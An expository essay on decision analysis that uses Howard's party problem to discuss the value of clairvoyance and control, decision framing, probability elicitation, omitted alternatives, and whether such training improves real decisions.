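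Shachter and Heckerman report that Howard suggested a more passive measure, the value of revelation, for people who find wizards hard to take seriously. It is how much better off the host would be on learning that the uncertainty had turned out in the best possible way. For the risk-neutral host, news of sun raises the value of the party from 48 dollars to 100, a gain of 52, which is also the value of control. News of rain raises it from 48 to 50, because the host can go indoors. Weighting the gains of 52 and 2 by their probabilities gives 22 dollars, which is the value of clairvoyance.

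Control and revelation have equal values in the party problem because the weather has no causes in the model. Shachter and Heckerman use income tax to show how the two values can differ. Being able to choose to pay no tax would be very pleasant, but learning that you will pay none is less so, since it may mean you have lost your job.

They also warn about side effects, drawing on W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. Kim's figure of 54.17 dollars applies only if the wizard changes the weather and nothing else she cares about.

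What the wizard controls also matters. A perfect detector would be worth about 20 dollars to Kim, up from about 9, but a detector that always reported sun would be worth nothing because its reports would give her no information about the weather.

### When the answer depends on the choice

Weather is an easy subject for a clairvoyant because it doesn't depend on where Kim holds the party. If she believed that holding it in the garden caused rain, the clairvoyant couldn't simply tell her tomorrow's weather, because the weather would depend on her choice.

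Many things a host would like to know depend on where she holds the party. Suppose Kim asks whether her guests will stay late. If they would stay late in the garden but leave early from the living room, neither "yes" nor "no" is correct until she chooses. If the clairvoyant said "yes", Kim could make the answer false by holding the party indoors. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), Heckerman and Shachter conclude that nobody, including the clairvoyant, can observe such a variable before the decision, so its value of information is undefined in the original model.

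Kim can instead ask what her guests would do at each location. The clairvoyant can answer that before she chooses, because her choice doesn't change the list of responses. A model that treats every such list as an uncertainty separate from the choice is in Howard canonical form. The decision can't affect any of the model's uncertainties, and a fixed rule determines everything the decision does affect from the choice and those uncertainties.

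Heckerman and Shachter work through the case of smoking and lung cancer. The analyst asks which of four kinds of person someone is, rather than whether that person will get cancer. The four kinds are people who would get cancer only if they smoked, only if they didn't, in either case, or in neither. The clairvoyant can say which kind a person is, and a test of how lung tissue reacts to smoke might provide a clue before the person decides whether to smoke.

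The drawback is that someone has to supply more probabilities. The chances of cancer with and without smoking do not determine how likely each of the four kinds is, so the analyst needs a third judgement. Kim's guests have two possible responses at each of three locations, which makes eight possible lists, so she would need seven probabilities instead of the three in the ordinary model.

The price can depend entirely on the extra judgements. Suppose a risk-neutral host can use only the garden or the living room, values a party at 100 dollars if the guests stay late and nothing otherwise, and thinks they are equally likely to stay or leave in either place. The party is then worth 50 dollars in both places. If the guests' mood alone decides whether they stay, they will do the same thing in both places, and the clairvoyant's answer is worth nothing. If half the time they would stay only in the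 garden and half the time only in the living room, the answer lets the host choose the right place every time, and it is worth 50 dollars.

The ordinary model has the same probabilities in both cases, so the host can't use it to work out which price is right. Heckerman and Shachter's example of a bet on a fair coin has the same structure as the second case. The chance of winning is one half whether you call heads or tails, but you would pay a good deal to know how the coin will land.

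## What the tree takes for granted, and whether the training carries over

Kim's calculations start from three locations, two kinds of weather, six values and a probability of sun. In *Decision Theory with the Magic Parts Highlighted*, a LessWrong post of 16 May 2023, the pseudonymous writer moridinamael uses the same party to argue that producing these inputs is the hard part. The host has to cut an enormous number of possible parties down to six prospects, put a value on each, and judge how likely rain is. The writer calls these steps, though not the arithmetic that follows, "magic", meaning that people do them easily but nobody can explain how in enough detail to write down a procedure.

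Decision analysts can accept most of this. McNamee and Celona put the clairvoyance test in a part of their handbook called "Using Intuition Effectively", so they probably did not mean it to replace intuition. One reader of the post had thought for years that the mathematics was trivial and that the only hard parts were formulating the problem and drawing out people's beliefs and preferences. Another objected that "magic" was just a new name for standard steps, and the critic conceded that the word might have confused more than it explained. How much Howard's tools help with these steps is still in dispute.

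### Cutting the party down to six prospects

The critic asks whether a single drop counts as rain, and what to do about lightning on a dry afternoon. The host must answer these questions to meet the clarity test, but rainfall thresholds of one and five millimetres both pass, so the host still has to judge which is useful.

Choosing the alternatives is harder. The critic wonders why the tree has no branch for a garden party with the cake kept indoors, or separate branches for garden parties with and without a piñata. This choice is part of framing, which means settling what a decision is about before analysing it. Howard and Abbas leave framing until chapter 17, eight chapters after the party problem.

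Tani and Parnell's handbook chapter *Frame the Decision Opportunity* breaks framing into steps that include raising issues, sorting them and drawing up a decision hierarchy. The hierarchy separates decisions the host has already made from those she must make now and those that can wait. Kim, the host, has already decided to hold a party tomorrow and must choose the location today, but decisions about the piñata can wait until the guests arrive.

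The decision about the piñata can wait only if it couldn't change the location, which Kim can check with arithmetic. Suppose the piñata adds value only in a sunny garden. With a 0.4 chance of sun, the risk-neutral host should choose the garden over the porch if the piñata is worth more than 20 dollars. Kim should stay indoors however good the piñata is, because her u-curve never rises above 4/3. With a 0.4 chance of sun, the garden's expected utility is therefore at most 0.53, compared with 0.63 for Indoors.

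Keeping the cake indoors could matter more, because it makes a wet garden party less bad. If it raised the value of that prospect from zero to about 24 dollars, Kim should choose the garden. A dry cake is unlikely to add that much, but Kim can use the calculation to see which detail is worth checking again.

The arithmetic can therefore help Kim prune the tree, but somebody first has to think of what belongs in it, such as the cake. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, observes that applied researchers give more attention to structuring decisions than standard decision theory does. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* offers a stopping rule: a model is "requisite" when its form and content are just sufficient to resolve the problem. The rule sensibly discourages adding branches forever, though the host has to judge when the problem is resolved.

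One of the post's readers noticed that the order of the location and the weather in the tree is another hidden judgement. In an influence diagram, the host has to make this judgement explicit, because she draws an arrow from the weather to her choice only if she will know the weather when she chooses.

In 2023 the critic thought that GPT-4, then a leading language model, could supply all the missing judgement about as well as a person. A GPT-4 answer in the comments put the weather before the choice of location, so the host knew the weather before choosing and had clairvoyance for free. When the model added the porch, it dropped the indoor party and put a 0.3 probability of rain on a branch where it was already raining.

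### Putting numbers on values and weather

The critic denies that a host has a hidden "true" utility function to consult, and says that she simply has feelings when she asks herself what she would prefer. The critic argues that such a function could compare a wet porch with a sunny day indoors only if it already contained that comparison.

Preference probabilities partly answer this. Kim never has to compare those two prospects directly, because each has its own preference probability. The best and worst prospects need no judgement, so four judgements are enough to settle all fifteen pairs. Kim gives the wet porch 0.32 and the sunny day indoors 0.57. If she then finds that she prefers the wet porch, her judgements are inconsistent and she can reconsider them. But she can't say where the four numbers came from, and the theory doesn't supply them. Its theorems prove that a person with consistent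 preferences has a utility function, but the person still has to work out what it is.

In later remarks, moridinamael compares preferences to the design of a vase. A designer who wants a vase to be strong, light, cheap and beautiful can't know how to trade these off until there are several good vases to pick up and compare. If Kim's preferences are like this, she may have formed her figure of 40 dollars for a sunny day indoors while answering the question, rather than finding a value she already held. She can still use the figure, though no later event can show that it was wrong. If she has checked it against her other figures, it is probably a better guide than an impulse.

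Her probability of sun is easier to check, because she will see what the weather does. Over many parties, she can see whether it was sunny on about 40% of the days when she gave sun a 0.4 chance. Analysts also have a well-developed method for eliciting this probability. Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, define encoding as extracting and quantifying a person's judgement about uncertain quantities. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, describe the five phases of the interview their group at SRI International used: motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying.

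In Kim's case, the interviewer would first ask whether she has any reason to want a particular answer. If she has just bought garden lights, for example, she may be hoping for sun. The two would then agree on a definition of rain that passes the clarity test.

In the next step, conditioning, the interviewer brings out what Kim knows and tries to correct common mistakes. She may be thinking about the dark cloud over the house and forgetting how often it rains at this time of year. Following the manual, the interviewer has her first estimate the chance of rain from the general information, then consider how far the cloud should move that estimate. When there are only two outcomes, people also tend to start from fifty-fifty and adjust too little, so the interviewer asks for one story that ends in sun and another that ends in rain. Asking for only one would be risky, because people find a coherent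 story likely even when several of its steps are unlikely.

Kim gives a number only at this point, using the wheel of fortune that Heckerman also recommends. The interviewer shows her a coloured sector that is plainly too small, then one that is plainly too large, and narrows the gap from there. Staël von Holstein and Matheson found that most people have trouble stating probabilities directly, and that many who prefer to do so have little confidence in their first answers later on. The wheel works best for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because people can't easily tell very small sectors apart.

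The last phase, verifying, shows the method's limits. In one of the manual's examples, an expert estimates how many tanks of a certain type a country will be using in five years. The answers imply that a number near 500 or 1,100 is more likely than one near 800. This could be a mistake, or the expert may believe that the army will buy many more tanks if they work in the tropics as well as the desert. The interviewer can't tell which from the curve. Staël von Holstein and Matheson say that examining a distribution can show what it implies, but not whether it matches the person's judgement.

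Interviewers can also introduce errors. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) warn in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* that analysts who elicit judgements often run into the biases they are trying to overcome, and that biased inputs can seriously damage the analysis.

The work grows quickly as the host adds uncertainties. As one of the post's readers explained, the probabilities of two events don't determine the probability of both. If Kim gives rain a 0.6 chance and gives her guests a 0.5 chance of arriving late, the chance of both could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. In general, ten yes-or-no events require 1,023 separate probabilities. An influence diagram can reduce that number greatly, but only where the host judges that one event is irrelevant to another.

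The critic is right that encoding improves a judgement without replacing it, but the post undervalues the arithmetic. Psychological research in the 1970s suggested that people are better at making simple judgements than at combining many of them. If so, a decision tree helps because the host only has to make the simple judgements, which people do fairly well, and the arithmetic combines them.

### What nobody has listed

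All these tools work on things somebody has already thought of. Chávez and Shachter call an uncertainty "small world" if the decision maker has defined it clearly enough for a clairvoyant to resolve it. "Large world" uncertainty covers the alternatives, events and preferences nobody has spelled out.

Kim's tree has no branch for renting a tent, and the clairvoyant, who gives no advice, would not suggest one. Suppose a tent costs 30 dollars to rent and, before that cost, a party in it would be worth 90 dollars to her in sun and 80 in rain. With a 0.4 chance of sun, her certain equivalent for the tent party would be 53.84 dollars, about 8 dollars more than for Indoors.

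The tent also lowers the most Kim should pay for clairvoyance, from $20.26 to about $12. With free clairvoyance she would do no better than before, because the garden is still best in sun and the tent only equals the living room in rain. Without clairvoyance she now does better, so clairvoyance adds less. The original figure was correct for her original tree, but it didn't show that the tree lacked a better alternative.

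An event missing from the tree can matter just as much. A pipe might burst in the living room and reduce the value of an indoor party to zero. If Kim thought the chance of this was above about 8.5%, she should move the party to the porch. Leaving the pipe out of her tree has the same effect as giving a burst zero probability. The value of clairvoyance on the weather can't reveal the omission, because she calculated it from the same tree. Once she thinks of the pipe, she can define the event, give it a probability and work out what a plumber's inspection is worth.

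To encourage such thoughts, Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend that analysts ask people to imagine that an extreme result has already happened and to explain it. Kim might picture herself the day after a disastrous party and remember the pipe. The exercise can also uncover unstated assumptions, such as that the guests will turn up. It may well lengthen her list, but she will never know that the list is complete.

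Chávez and Shachter think planning for everything is infeasible and probably incoherent. They hope instead that an alternative's flexibility in the small world will indicate how well it would do in the large one. This seems reasonable for surprises that resemble the listed uncertainty, such as a cold wind. But the porch counts as flexible because it does fairly well across different chances of sun, which is no reason to expect it to do well if there is a wasps' nest in its roof.

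### Does the training carry over?

No published study appears to test whether the party problem itself improves anyone's decisions. Such a study would need to compare the choices made outside class by people who learned with it and by similar people who learned some other way. Exam results aren't enough to show an improvement, because a student can get full marks on the party problem without doing any of the work that the critic calls magic.

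The results of real decisions are a poor measure too, because luck affects them so much. Suppose all hosts are risk-neutral and face a 0.4 chance of sun, and every trained host chooses the porch while every untrained host chooses the garden. The trained hosts do 8 dollars better on average, but the weather changes a host's result by 70 dollars on the porch and 100 in the garden. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 440 hosts in each group, or about 14,000 if the training moved only one host in five from the garden to the porch. The hosts would also have to give their parties on different days or in different places, since neighbours have the same weather on the same afternoon.

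A researcher could study how people decide rather than how their decisions turn out, which would take far fewer participants. Trained people might list more alternatives, or turn down a forecast that couldn't change their choice. Giving them an unfamiliar decision months after the course, with no alternatives supplied, would show whether they had kept these habits. Whether the habits lead to better decisions would still depend on whether the method is a good one, which critics of expected utility dispute.

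Vaniver, who restated Howard's rules on LessWrong, took a semester course in decision analysis and summarised it there in 2011. When a reader was horrified that two hours of reading could cover a semester, Vaniver replied that the posts left out much of the course, including several full case studies, many smaller examples and a good deal of spreadsheet work. Vaniver thought the practice examples were probably the most valuable part left out. The course also spent a lecture or two on eliciting judgements, which Vaniver called "a big deal" but didn't understand well enough to give general advice about.

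This is some support for teaching through cases like the party, but it is the opinion of one student, Vaniver, who already knew economics and wargaming and found the course easy. Vaniver also thought a few hours with the textbook would give an ordinary student most of the benefit. None of this describes a decision that anyone later made differently.

People can also learn the method, approve of it and never use it. moridinamael complains that members of the LessWrong community call the axioms of expected utility the best framework for making decisions but never use them that way. This is an impression rather than a survey result, but a researcher could easily check it by asking former students when they last drew a tree for a decision of their own.
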